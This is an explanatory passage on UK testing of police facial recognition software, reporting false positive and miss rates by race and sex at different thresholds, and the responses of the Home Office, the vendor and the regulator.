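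With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and applied a range of thresholds:

| Group | Missed at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.1% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 1.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
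| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but missed 8.1% of the people on file, and it missed Black people most often. At 0.8 it missed only 1%, but Black women had about 25 times the false positive rate of Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their actual false positive rate at 0.8 could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for White people.

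The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is on file. In the laboratory's tests, it exceeded 99% only at thresholds below about 0.8, where false positives were common and their rates differed greatly between demographic groups. Police also search a database about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, often with pictures from security cameras or doorbells, so the laboratory's rates may not apply to police searches.

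The people at risk are those already on file, because a false positive can make them suspects. The National Physical Laboratory points out that who appears in the search photographs can matter more than bias in the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates when every group was searched for equally, and 9% when searches were in proportion to arrests. That 9% is still well above their share of the arrests, which was about 1%. Part of the difference comes from the test database, in which a sixth of the custody photographs show Black women.

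In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that police could use without significant differences between groups, and that trained staff check every match in the meantime. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces had earlier got a measure against the bias overturned after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects.

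Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to *Police*, Parallel Parliament's record of government answers. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it more than a year later and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.
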